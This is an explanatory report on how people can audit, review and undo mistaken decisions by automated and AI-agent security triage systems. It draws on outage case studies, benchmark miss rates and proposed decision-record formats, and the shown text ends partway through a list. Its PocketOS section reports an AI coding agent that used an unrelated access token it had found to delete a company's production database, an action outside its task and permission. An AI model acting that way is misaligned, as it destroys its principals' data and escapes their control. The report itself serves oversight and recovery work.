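# Auditing and reversing the decisions of autonomous AI systems in security operations

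## What do automated security triage systems decide?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that uses tools to monitor an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them, together with those tools. The tools produce an alert when they detect activity that may be an attack. Most alerts concern harmless activity, such as a nightly backup or an employee logging in from a hotel. Triage means deciding whether an alert is harmless, needs investigation or calls for action.

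People used to do nearly all of this sorting. Software now does a growing part of it, including agents, in which an AI model chooses steps and carries them out through software tools. Such a system makes two decisions with consequences outside the SOC. It can close an alert, after which probably nobody will look at it again, and it can act on one, for instance by disconnecting a computer from the network. If either decision is wrong, whether people can discover the error, overrule the system and repair the damage depends on how its designers built it and on what the organisation records and rehearses.

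### One alert, from detection to closure

*SecODD*, a proposal for governing automated cyber defence (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), describes a case that includes most of the steps. Kang and colleagues made the case up to try out their framework and did not measure a working SOC. In the case, an agent detects mass renaming of files on a critical application server, which is often a trace of ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files and holds them for payment. The agent isolates the server from the network, ends the open sessions and freezes a service account, which is an account that programs use to log in. But the renaming was an approved bulk migration, and the quarantine disrupts a service that customers depend on. The isolation was a mistake even though Kang and colleagues assume that the evidence was complete, that a person could have stepped in within the set time and that the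 rollback worked.

John Hubbard, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says every SOC collects data, detects threats in it, triages the alerts, investigates the ones that matter and responds to real threats. In the case of the renamed files, an endpoint tool, a program on each laptop and server that records what other programs do there, would most likely detect the threat. The tool matches the burst of renaming against a rule or a learned pattern and raises an alert. The alert goes into a SIEM (security information and event management) system, a database where analysts can search logs and alerts from the whole organisation.

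An alert alone rarely contains enough information for a decision, so the next step is enrichment, which adds context from other sources. The prototype agent in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) adds the importance of the affected machine and any match with known threats. It then escalated an alert about a known malicious file on an important computer in the personnel department, and closed one about suspicious web traffic that came from a software build system and showed no other signs of a threat. The prototype got a perfect score, but the test had only six synthetic alerts, so the result is weak evidence. In the migration case, the decisive fact was the approved maintenance window, which the organisation had not told the agent about.

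*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes two outcomes for each alert in first-tier triage: the analyst or system closes it, or escalates it to more experienced staff. Older automation makes this decision with a playbook, a fixed sequence of checks and responses written in advance. In the announcement behind Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*, the security company SentinelOne dismisses playbooks as decision trees that break when events don't follow the script. SentinelOne sells the alternative, but the description is fair. An agent built on a large language model (LLM) chooses each query based on the results of the last one, so it can follow a case that no playbook author foresaw. This flexibility makes its decisions harder to audit, because an auditor can read a playbook's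 possible paths before it runs but can learn an agent's path only from whatever record it leaves.

If the verdict is "attack", the system or an analyst may apply containment, which means limiting a suspected attack through actions such as isolating a computer, disabling an account, ending sessions or blocking an address. Many organisations require a person's approval first. If the verdict is "harmless", the case receives a label and perhaps a reason, and leaves the queue.

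### Wrongful containment and wrongful closure

Wrongful containment is the containment of harmless activity, as in the migration case. Wrongful closure is the dismissal of an alert that showed a real attack. The two errors cause different harm, but the most important difference for oversight is who discovers them.

Organisations mostly learn about the mistakes in which a triage system was too aggressive, because those mistakes prompt complaints. Customers complain when they cannot reach a service, as does a team whose migration has stopped halfway, and these complaints reach the SOC. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that user reports trigger a SOC response for 77% of respondents, compared with 78% for automated SIEM alerts and 86% for endpoint alerts. When a system wrongly closes an alert, the attacker stays quiet, users notice nothing, and the SOC has discarded the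 kind of signal it mostly relies on. The SOC may then find the intrusion only if the intruder trips another alert, an analyst goes hunting for hidden intrusions (63% in the same survey), or the damage becomes visible. There are exceptions to this pattern, since a wrongly blocked internet address may bother nobody for months, and ransomware becomes obvious within hours of a missed warning.

Measurement does little to correct the bias. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that only 25% of practitioners track recall, the share of real threats that their AI tools catch, while 45% track time and cost savings. Part of the reason is surely practical, since computing recall requires knowing which attacks the tools missed.

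Designers can usually reduce false positives by accepting more missed attacks, or the reverse. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, put a language model at the end of a detection pipeline in a simulated environment modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The model removed 90% of the false positives it received, which is the kind of reduction SOCs want, but it also dismissed between 31% and 44% of the attacks.

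Tsegai and colleagues found similar miss rates when they replayed four days of recorded network activity through a working SIEM and gave 1,247 alerts to five common designs of LLM agent. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%. The investigation traces partly explain these misses. When an agent's searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, as if the lack of records showed that the activity was harmless. The agents also ran about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating it, even though only escalated alerts get further review. The researchers used these findings to build a design in which a separate agent challenges each proposed verdict, and it missed 3.1% of the attack alerts.

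These rates need careful interpretation. Of the 225 attack alerts in the benchmark, 220 concerned attackers probing a web server for hidden directories or weak plug-ins, and busy analysts might also dismiss such alerts. Only two showed an intruder gaining higher privileges. Canale's work is a single-author preprint on simulated attacks. Neither study reports the miss rate of a commercial product in use.

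Automated triage should be compared with human teams that leave some alerts uninvestigated. IT-Online's *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026) reports a survey for the vendor Prophet Security in which organisations left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents said that an uninvestigated alert had later become a material incident. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* cites another vendor, Dropzone AI, which puts the uninvestigated share at 55%. Both companies have a commercial interest in these figures because they sell products to address the problem. But an alert that nobody opens has the same effect as one that a system wrongly closes, and it leaves even less of a trace.

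### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Because attacks are rare among alerts, even a very accurate triage system can be wrong about most of the alerts it labels as attacks. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of them real, and its triage system correctly classifies 99% of the real alerts and 99% of the harmless ones. The system will label about 110 alerts a day as attacks, and about 100 of those will be harmless.

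| Per day | Real (10) | Harmless (9,990) |
|---|---|---|
| System flags | 9.9 | 99.9 |
| System closes | 0.1 | 9,890.1 |

The system flags about 110 alerts a day, of which 9.9, or about 9%, are real. If it isolated a machine each time it flagged an alert, it would do so wrongly about 100 times a day. It also closes one real alert every ten days, which makes about 36 missed attacks a year if each real alert is a separate attack.

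The general rule is short. Let p be the share of alerts that are real, s the share of real alerts that the system flags and f the share of harmless alerts that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged alerts that are real is then

s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

When p is one in a thousand, the second term of the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny. Cutting f from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of flagged alerts that are real from 9% to about 50%. The simplest way to cut f is to require more evidence before flagging an alert, but the system then wrongly closes more real alerts.

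The same formula shows why benchmark scores are a poor guide to performance in other settings. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, 18% of the alerts were attacks, and about 95% of the alerts their best design escalated were real. If that design kept the same error rates where one alert in a thousand is real, about 8% of the alerts it escalated would be real.

Two of the assumptions are at least debatable. One attack often sets off several alerts, so a wrongly closed alert need not mean an undetected intruder, which is why Canale counts closed attack alerts and lost attacks separately. The figure of 10,000 alerts a day also describes a large organisation. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) gives upwards of 3,000 a day for enterprises, while *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a median of roughly 100 in Prophet Security's survey. At 100 alerts a day and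 the same rates, the system would wrongly close a real alert about once in three years, leaving the organisation with almost no failures to learn from.

### Auditability, reviewability and recoverability

Some decisions will be wrong, so it matters what people can do afterwards. A system is auditable if an authorised person can later reconstruct and verify what it did and on what basis. If the agent in the migration case is auditable, an investigator can establish when it isolated the server, which alert it was responding to, and which version of the model and its rules it was using. The investigator can also check that nobody has changed the record since.

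A decision is reviewable if the records let a reviewer judge whether it was right, including the human and organisational choices behind it. Cobbe, Lee and Singh set out this idea in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), which calls for organisational as well as technical records, so that people can assess both a single decision and the whole process that led to it. For the isolated server, the relevant records would include who gave the agent power over production machines and why nobody connected the agent to the maintenance schedule. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adds a stricter requirement for one class of records, which is that a reader should be able to understand the decision from a single record made at the time, without piecing it together from several stages.

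Recoverability means that people can find and repair the effects of a wrong decision within an acceptable time. It concerns the affected server, sessions and account rather than the records of the decision.

A system's decisions can be auditable, reviewable or recoverable without having the other two properties. An agent may keep an unalterable log of every command but omit the context that would show the commands were foolish, which makes the log auditable but hardly reviewable. A thorough case file in an editable document lets a reviewer judge the decision but gives no assurance that the file is the original. A button that reconnects the server in seconds makes the isolation recoverable, but if the system logged nothing, the same migration can trigger the same mistake again. A complete record may show exactly why an agent wrongly dismissed an alert, but the decision is not recoverable if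 the attacker left with the data six months earlier.

Buyers seem to want an audit trail somewhat more than a way to undo actions. The vendor Strike48 asked security and IT leaders what they would need before trusting agents to act on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*, 53% named a full audit trail of every action and the data behind it, and 40% named a reliable way to undo any action.

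### Use in late 2026

Estimates of the share of SOCs that use AI range from a quarter to nearly all, mostly because the surveys ask about different things. BetaNews' *Manual SecOps work persists despite widespread AI adoption* reports 99%, from a survey for the workflow vendor Tines, but "uses AI" can mean that an analyst asks a chatbot to explain a log entry. Infosecurity Magazine's *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* gives 25%, from an October 2026 report by the threat-intelligence vendor Flashpoint. Flashpoint asked about active use of agentic tools in defence, and another 20% of respondents were running closed pilots.

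The two SANS surveys are the closest to independent evidence, although vendors sponsored both and Bromiley works for Prophet Security. Crowley surveyed 444 people and found that 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined SOC workflow. In Bromiley's survey of 536 practitioners, 78% use AI in their security strategy, and 39% named automated incident response as a use. Only 7% of the users called their deployment fully autonomous, meaning it runs with very little oversight. A World Economic Forum paper, summarised in Help Net Security's *Security teams are turning to AI to survive alert overload* (2026), reports that 77% of organisations use AI in cybersecurity and that security teams are starting to test agentic systems. Kang and colleagues likewise write that fully unattended cyber defence "is not yet ordinary practice".

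Vendors' surveys suggest faster movement. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), Strike48's survey from May, found that 36% of organisations had agents in production for a single use case. The company's survey for the second half of the year found that 74% had deployed them in the SOC. Adoption may well have risen, but the two results are hard to compare because the first survey had 100 respondents and the second 534, and "deployed" is a looser test than "in production". The later survey is more useful on what agents are allowed to do. In 47% of teams, people still carry out the actions or approve them beforehand, while 23% let agents act within set boundaries and 30% allow high or full autonomy.

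A few companies publish counts from their own operations. Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos told PCQuest that autonomous functions review, resolve and close more than half of the cases in its managed detection service, which has over 60,000 customers. SentinelOne claims more than 8,500 autonomous investigations of critical alerts a day. If the Sophos figure is right, unattended closure is already routine at large scale and much more common than unattended containment. Mistaken closures are also the hardest errors to notice, and a count of closed cases includes them.

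## What has happened when automated defences made mistakes?

For decades, antivirus programs have quarantined and deleted files without human approval, so the record of their mistakes is much longer than that of agents built on language models. The cases that vendors and customers have described in detail are outages. In most of them, the vendor stopped the fault much faster than customers could repair the damage.

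### McAfee's quarantined system file, April 2010

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers DAT 5958, a routine update of its virus definitions, the patterns its scanner looks for in files. One pattern in the update matched svchost.exe, a legitimate program that Windows uses to run background services. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, the scanner identified the file as the virus W32/Wecorl.a and blocked or quarantined it. The computers then lost their network connection or restarted in an endless loop. The scanner worked as designed, but the faulty pattern led to wrongful containment. Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* (2010) cites a notice in which McAfee admitted that it had not tested Service Pack 3 together with version 8.7 of its corporate scanner.

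Users noticed the error first. According to the security news site Krebs on Security (2010), McAfee released the update at 6 a.m. Pacific time (9 a.m. Eastern). Users started a thread of complaints on its support forum at 9:54 a.m., less than an hour later if that time is Eastern. McAfee had removed the update from its corporate download servers by the time it issued a statement, shortly before 2 p.m. Eastern.

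*McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010) reproduces the message that the scanner showed users, which listed the file, the supposed virus, and the versions of the scan engine and the definitions. This short record was enough for an administrator with a dead computer to connect the failure to that morning's update.

McAfee soon released a small patch, EXTRA.DAT, that suppressed the bad pattern, but delivering it was hard. Many companies distributed definitions through McAfee's management server, which had spread the faulty update quickly but could not reach computers that had lost their network connection. Somebody had to start each of these in safe mode, a minimal form of Windows, copy the patch onto it, and restore svchost.exe if it was missing. One of Bruneau's readers expected to walk to 1,000 machines with a USB stick. Another got around the manual work with a script that ran whenever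 a computer started, though it worked only where svchost.exe was still in place.

Computers that had received the update were at risk even if they still seemed to be working normally. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a US government alert, therefore told users to install the next version of the definitions before running any scan.

McAfee said the incident affected less than 0.5% of its corporate accounts, according to ITPro's *McAfee apologises as update cripples Windows XP PCs*. A security specialist told Dark Reading that one Swedish telephone company lost the use of 17,000 machines. Both figures may be right, because a company with 17,000 disabled computers counts as one account. McAfee published no total repair time. The scanner's quarantine kept a copy of the file in many cases, so customers' permanent loss was mostly working time.

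### Defender's deleted shortcuts, January 2023

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a security product for organisations, includes a rule that stops macros, small programs inside Office documents, from calling certain Windows functions. On 13 January 2023, an update made the rule match Windows shortcuts, the small files behind the icons in the start menu and taskbar, and Defender deleted them. The problem began at 08:51 UTC, according to AppRiver, a service provider that passed on Microsoft's notice. The programs were still installed, but employees could no longer open them from their usual icons.

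*Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023) describes Microsoft's repair. A corrected update stopped the false detections but did not restore the deleted shortcuts. To restore them, administrators had to run a script on the affected computers, and users had to log out and back in. The script recreated shortcuts for many common programs, and later versions also searched the snapshots that Windows sometimes keeps of a disk's earlier contents. If no snapshot contained a shortcut to a less common program, the script might not restore it unless an administrator added the program to the script by hand. Microsoft was still improving the script on 23 January, ten days after the deletions. ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update* reports that some users had trouble with it and wrote their own.

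Defender's central log recorded the time, computer, file name and folder of each blocked item, so many administrators could list what they had lost. Customers on cheaper plans could not search this log and had to check each computer. The log may also have been incomplete. *Latest Defender Update KB2267602 Bug Deletes Shortcuts* reports complaints from administrators that some deletions never appeared in the console and that the deleted files were not in quarantine. These complaints were informal and came from the first hours of the incident, but they would explain why Microsoft had to rebuild shortcuts from a list of programs.

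Customers who ran the rule in audit mode received the same faulty update, but the rule deleted nothing for them because in that mode Defender logs a match without acting on it.

Microsoft handled a similar error better in 2026. Underhill's *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (2026) reports that after an update on 30 April, Defender flagged root certificates from the company DigiCert as malware and in some cases removed them. Windows uses root certificates to check whether it can trust websites and software. Hanspal's *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware* (2026) told DigiCert's customers that a further update should restore the certificates automatically. But Tech Newsday's *Microsoft Defender flags DigiCert root certificates as malware in false positive* (2026) reports that some users had already reinstalled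 their operating systems because they believed the alert, which the update could not undo.

### CrowdStrike's defective update, July 2024

The CrowdStrike outage was much larger, but it was caused by a defective update rather than a triage error such as mistaking harmless activity for an attack. The security company's sensor is an endpoint program that runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. On 19 July 2024, the sensor crashed while processing the update, and Windows crashed with it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total.

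According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the sensor crashed because its code supplied only 20 values to a type of detection rule defined with 21 input fields. The company had added this rule type in February to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The mismatch did no harm for months because the early rules all accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. One of two new rules released on 19 July required a particular value there. CrowdStrike's validation software passed the rule because it was also built for 21 inputs. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it went past the end of the list in memory and crashed.

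CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released the faulty update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Computers that first came online after the withdrawal were not affected.

Computers that had already crashed could not always download the corrected file. The defective file was still on their disks, and the sensor's driver loads early when Windows starts so that it can catch malware that also starts early. After each restart, the sensor read the defective file and crashed the computer again, often before it could connect and download the replacement. Some computers downloaded it in time. CrowdStrike recommended a wired connection because it comes up faster than Wi-Fi, and Microsoft's *KB5042421* mentions customers who succeeded after several restarts.

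People had to repair many of the others one at a time. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) gives instructions for building a USB drive that starts a computer and repairs it. For a cloud server, an administrator could detach the disk, connect it to a healthy server, delete the defective file and move the disk back. If a computer's disk was encrypted, somebody might also have to find its recovery key. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July. The next day it added the defective file to its list of known malicious files, which could repair some computers with good network connections without anyone visiting them.

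More than 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, nearly eleven days after the release. Those percentages cover all of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, including those that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers back in service was probably lower. Repairing the computers could not undo the hours of lost service. The cause was fairly easy to establish. Crash reports identified the sensor's driver, the file's timestamp showed whether a computer had the good or the bad version, and customers could use a dashboard to list the computers probably affected.

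### Staged release

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike released detection rules like the one that failed on 19 July without these stages, because it treated the rules as configuration data and wanted them to reach customers quickly. It relied on the validation software, a stress test from March and the success of four earlier rules of the same type, none of which had tested the 21st field.

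In a staged release, the vendor sends an update to a small group of computers and watches them before sending it to larger groups. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the 8.5 million affected devices and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. A short wait would probably have been enough to reveal the fault, since the sensor crashed the next time Windows reported an event of the relevant kind. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for detection rules and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

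Sending updates to a test group first was not new in 2024. In 2010, a commenter on Bruneau's page wrote that his organisation did this with McAfee's definitions and that it had worked well. The practice delays the update for everyone else, which matters when the update is meant to stop an attack that is already spreading.

Staging also works only for failures that somebody can see. CrowdStrike says it should catch crashes, jumps in false positives and performance problems. An update that makes a detection tool miss a kind of attack causes none of these, so it could pass every stage unnoticed. A new version of a triage agent that closes too many alerts could also pass, unless the organisation tests it on known attacks.

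### PocketOS's deleted database, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. The agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. According to the founder's account, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a problem with login credentials and chose to solve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one deletion request, and the database was gone in nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete production data.

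Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later he still didn't know whether recovery was possible. The newest backup he could use was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while customers arrived to collect cars. Railway then recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reported from Crane's post of 27 April. The recovery couldn't undo Saturday's disruption, and PocketOS presumably also had to merge the recovered data with whatever the firms had entered in the meantime.

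Crane wrote his account before the recovery, and Railway disputes parts of it. He said that the backups had been deleted with the database and that Railway offered no tokens with narrower permissions. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab said that the backups had only looked unavailable and that narrower tokens existed, though he conceded that the company had not made the choice obvious. They agree on the most important design fault, which was that the API, the interface for other software, deleted volumes immediately with no undo. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

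The record of the deletion consists of the request and what Crane calls the agent's confession. The request identifies the volume, and both Crane and Abdelwahab reproduce it. In the confession, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. A language model asked to explain an action will usually produce a plausible explanation, but this does not establish what led to the action. The co-founder of a security vendor complained in TechRadar's *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities* that the text listed the agent's errors but left the cause of the decision unknown.

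The PocketOS incident is evidence about agents with broad permissions, not about SOC tools, because the agent was writing software and had no alerts to judge. But an agent that isolates servers and disables accounts also needs powerful credentials, and the instructions in its prompt will not stop it from misusing them any more than they did at PocketOS. Effective protections would have been a token that could manage only domains and a delay before the deletion became final.

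### LLM agents in live security work

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an LLM security agent wrongly containing harmless activity, or wrongly closing a real alert, in live use. The miss rates from Canale and from Tsegai and colleagues come from tests, and the migration case is invented. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), commented on a press report of a live error outside a SOC, in which a consumer AI assistant removed another customer from a gym's waiting list and could not reverse the action.

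One explanation is that organisations rarely let these agents act alone. A security software seller writing in TechRadar says that most tightly restrict automated repair or only let it observe. That could explain why there are few wrongful containments to report, but not why there are no known wrongful closures. If unattended closure is as common as Sophos claims, some of those closures are almost certainly wrong, and the lack of known cases reflects gaps in reporting more than accuracy.

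In the nearest documented case, Microsoft Entra, a service that manages logins, locked people out of their accounts at many organisations in April 2025. Published reports do not attribute the lockouts to a language model. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes its author's own lockout. He checked the audit log and found a component he had never heard of, MACE Credential Revocation, which is part of a system for passing on warnings about leaked passwords. It had appeared in his organisation's system at 05:00:42 UTC and invalidated his existing login sessions at 05:01.

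The log recorded the component, the time and the change, but not the reason. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that customers received different explanations from Microsoft. Cyber Security News relayed one in which Microsoft had accidentally logged some users' login tokens and invalidated them as a precaution, which set off false warnings that their credentials had leaked. The date is also uncertain, because the article places the alerts on 20 April and the blocked author's log points to the 19th. The action was partly auditable, but customers could not review it because the decisive facts were inside Microsoft.

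### What the known cases leave out

In all the major cases, the fault also damaged something the repair depended on. McAfee's update cut the network connection the management server needed, and CrowdStrike's kept computers from staying on long enough to download the correction. Defender apparently deleted shortcuts without keeping copies in quarantine. At PocketOS, the request that deleted the database also hid its backups. Recovery depended on things the fault had not reached, such as a USB drive, an old disk snapshot or the provider's own copies. A plan to reverse an agent's actions through the agent itself, or with the same credentials and network, may therefore fail when it is needed.

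People could also see the damage in these cases. When a vendor's update breaks thousands of computers on the same morning, their owners compare experiences and journalists ask questions. An agent that wrongly isolates one server affects one organisation, which has little reason to publicise the mistake. Even a serious loss can go almost unnoticed. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer asked for help after losing a volume through the same API. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway changed the API only after Crane's post spread widely.

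Missed attacks are much less likely than outages to become public. Somebody has to discover the intrusion, trace it to an alert that the system closed, and publish an embarrassing account of it. Suppose that automated defences cause 1,000 outages and miss 10,000 attacks. If one outage in ten but only one missed attack in a thousand leads to a detailed public report, there would be reports of 100 outages and 10 missed attacks. These numbers are invented, but they show how public reports could make outages look more common than missed attacks when the opposite is true.

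The known cases are good evidence of how outages happen and what repair involves, but they are a very poor basis for estimating how often each kind of error occurs. A security team that designed its controls around these cases would worry about wrongly isolated servers and pay too little attention to wrongly closed alerts.

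## What must be recorded to reconstruct a decision?

After the Microsoft Entra lockouts of 2025, customers could see from the log what had happened but not why. A decision record is the stored account of one decision. It should let a reviewer who was not there work out what information the system had, what it did and whether that was reasonable. Published advice on what to record consists mostly of proposals. The best evidence from practice comes from an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, which investigators reconstructed partly from the records of the agents that carried it out.

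### The contents of a decision record

A sufficient record has nine items, and each answers a question that a reviewer is likely to ask.

| Item | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Alert and evidence, as the agent received them | What did the agent have to go on at that moment? |
| Missing data | Which sources did it never search, and which searches failed or found nothing? |
| Versions of the model, prompt, policy and playbook | Exactly which system made the decision? |
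| Tool calls, with arguments and results | What did the agent look up or change, and what came back? |
| Confidence | How certain was the verdict, and did it pass the threshold for acting? |
| Alternatives considered | Did the system weigh a milder action or an innocent explanation? |
| Authority | Whose permission did the agent act under, and did it cover this machine? |
| Approvals | Who agreed, when, and what did that person see? |
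| Observed effect | What happened to the machine, its users and the suspected attack? |

The evidence must be stored as it stood when the agent made the decision, because the data in a SIEM keeps changing. Late logs arrive, lists of known threats grow, and someone corrects a server's importance rating. A reviewer who repeats the agent's search a week later may see facts that the agent did not have and blame it unfairly.

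SC Media, a security trade publication, recommends recording similar evidence in its guide to incidents involving agents. It adds an inventory of the tools the agent could have used, which helps a reviewer tell whether the agent ignored a source or could not reach it. The guide also asks for a "decision trace" showing what the agent had available at each step, what it selected and what result it got. It advises against requiring the model's internal reasoning, because most production systems do not expose it, and treats any summary of that reasoning as unverified.

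The record should list only the alternatives that left a trace, such as a second verdict from a checking agent or a milder action that a policy rule excluded. A list the model generates later at a reviewer's request is no better evidence than the agent's confession at PocketOS.

Authority can be hard to trace when one agent hands work to another. SC Media suggests that an organisation should be able to produce, within two minutes, the whole chain linking any credential an agent is using to a responsible person. The record should also show what the credential permits. At PocketOS, such an entry would have shown that a token meant for web domains could also delete the production database.

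A confidence score means little until someone has checked how often verdicts with that score are right. The effect of an action also needs a separate check, because a tool's reply that it accepted a command does not show whether the computer went offline or what stopped working as a result.

### A record for the mistaken isolation

A short record of the migration case, in which the agent mistook approved work for ransomware, might look like this. The values are invented.

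| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert | 02:14:05 UTC, mass file renaming on server APP-07, rated critical |
| Evidence | Endpoint log showing 4,312 files renamed in 90 seconds by service account svc-files |
| Searches | Known malware: no match. Recent logins: nothing unusual |
| Required sources not searched | **Change calendar: no connection configured** |
| Versions | Model 4.2, prompt 31, containment policy 12, ransomware playbook 8 |
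| Confidence | 0.93, with a threshold of 0.90 for isolation |
| Alternatives | Stop the renaming process only; policy 12 excludes this for critical servers |
| Authority | Agent account soc-agent-3; the head of the SOC granted isolation rights on 3 March |
| Approval | None required; the system notified the on-call analyst at 02:14:12 |
| Actions | Isolate APP-07, end 41 sessions, freeze svc-files; the tools accepted all three |
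| Observed effect | 02:15 server offline. 02:21 customer portal failing. 02:50 migration team reports approved work. 03:05 service restored |

The fourth field shows that the agent never consulted the calendar that listed the migration. Without that field, a reviewer could notice that the calendar was missing from the list of searches only if they already knew the calendar existed and thought to look for it.

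The agent cannot reliably fill in this field itself because it cannot list sources nobody told it about. Other software has to compare the agent's searches with a list of sources the organisation considers necessary before an isolation. If the change calendar is missing from that list, the field would be empty and the record would look complete.

The record of a closed alert should show whether each search found nothing, failed, or was never run. Most of the agent designs Tsegai and colleagues tested tended to dismiss attack alerts after empty searches. With this record, a SOC could find every closure that rested on empty searches and have an analyst check those first.

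### The finding schema of Fatouros and colleagues

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes one of the more detailed formats, intended for banks and other financial firms. The agents report every conclusion as a "finding", a structured entry with 22 required fields. These include severity, confidence, supporting evidence, tool calls with their arguments, documents retrieved, the model's version, recommended actions and the level of human approval needed. The software rejects any finding that does not fit the format.

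Each finding also links to a "security context", a fixed set of permissions that the software creates when a task begins. The context lists the organisation, the user and their role, the data and tools the agent may use, what triggered the task and when the permissions expire. The software blocks any step without a valid context and logs the blocked step and the rule it would have broken. A reviewer can therefore look up the authority behind a finding and what the agent tried to do without authority.

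In an example from Fatouros and colleagues, an agent examines an email that appears to impersonate a client and asks for a transfer of €184,000. The agent rates the severity as medium with a confidence of 0.71 and recommends holding the payment and drafting a notice to the regulator. The software then waits for an analyst to countersign. The evidence field contains references to the stored email, the SIEM alert and a profile of how the client normally writes, but no copies of them.

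Storing a reference to evidence, rather than a copy, keeps confidential material out of the dashboards and reports that display the finding. But the reference works only as long as the original stays where it was. If the mail system deletes messages after 90 days, a reviewer who follows a reference to an email after that will find nothing. A hash of the email, a short code computed from its contents, would reveal a later change but could not restore the text. For evidence that decided the verdict, a protected copy seems worth the extra exposure.

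Alongside the findings, the software keeps an append-only log of every prompt, retrieval, tool call, model call, approval, report and refusal. It adds entries but never edits existing ones. If an analyst corrects a finding, the software adds a new entry that refers to the original, so a reviewer can see the mistake, the correction and what people believed at each point.

Compared with the nine items above, the format lacks fields for missing data, alternatives and the observed effect, although the log would contain the tools' replies. The design does report the health of its connections to other systems, so it would show that a change calendar had stopped responding, but not that a calendar had never been connected.

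The paper offers an architecture and an evaluation plan, which Fatouros and colleagues say they have not yet carried out. They intend to run six tasks on a single workstation with synthetic data. One target is that at least 95% of findings have entries in the fields for evidence, retrieved documents, tool calls, model and confidence. The mistaken isolation could pass that test, because it had plenty of evidence for the wrong conclusion. A more useful target is that somebody with the log can find the cause of a failed task in under five minutes. That test would cover only the failures the researchers chose, but it would measure whether the records work for their purpose.

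### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Storing the alert and the prompt may not be enough to reconstruct an agent's decision, because running the model again may not reproduce it. With traditional software, an investigator can often reproduce an error by feeding the same input into the same version.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote together, warns that identical-looking prompts can lead to different actions. One reason is that a language model builds its output from small pieces of text and usually picks each piece at random from several likely ones. A different choice early on can lead to a different search, whose results change the rest of the investigation. Reducing the randomness helps, but tiny rounding differences in the provider's hardware can still change which piece is picked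 when two are almost equally likely.

By the time of the review, the server is back online, the SIEM contains new logs, and the vendor may have updated or retired the model.

A few reruns can mislead a reviewer. Suppose the agent wrongly isolates a server in 5% of runs on a particular input. Three reruns would all leave the server alone about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), and the reviewer might conclude that the log was wrong or the problem had been fixed. The recorded outputs are the evidence of what the agent did, because a rerun only shows what the model tends to do.

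Information about tendencies is still useful. A reviewer could run the same version of the model 100 times on the recorded search results, then 100 times with the calendar entry added. If the agent isolated the server in 80 of the first runs and 5 of the second, the missing calendar entry was very probably the problem. This experiment also depends on recorded outputs, because the reviewer could not recreate the original conditions without them.

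### Choices made before the alert

The record of the isolation shows that nobody had connected the calendar, but it does not explain why. For that, a reviewer needs records from long before the alert, which is the main concern of *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. Its framework divides automated decision-making into four stages:

- **Commissioning** covers buying the system, defining the problem and assessing the likely impact.
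- **Model building** covers collecting and preparing data, training and testing.
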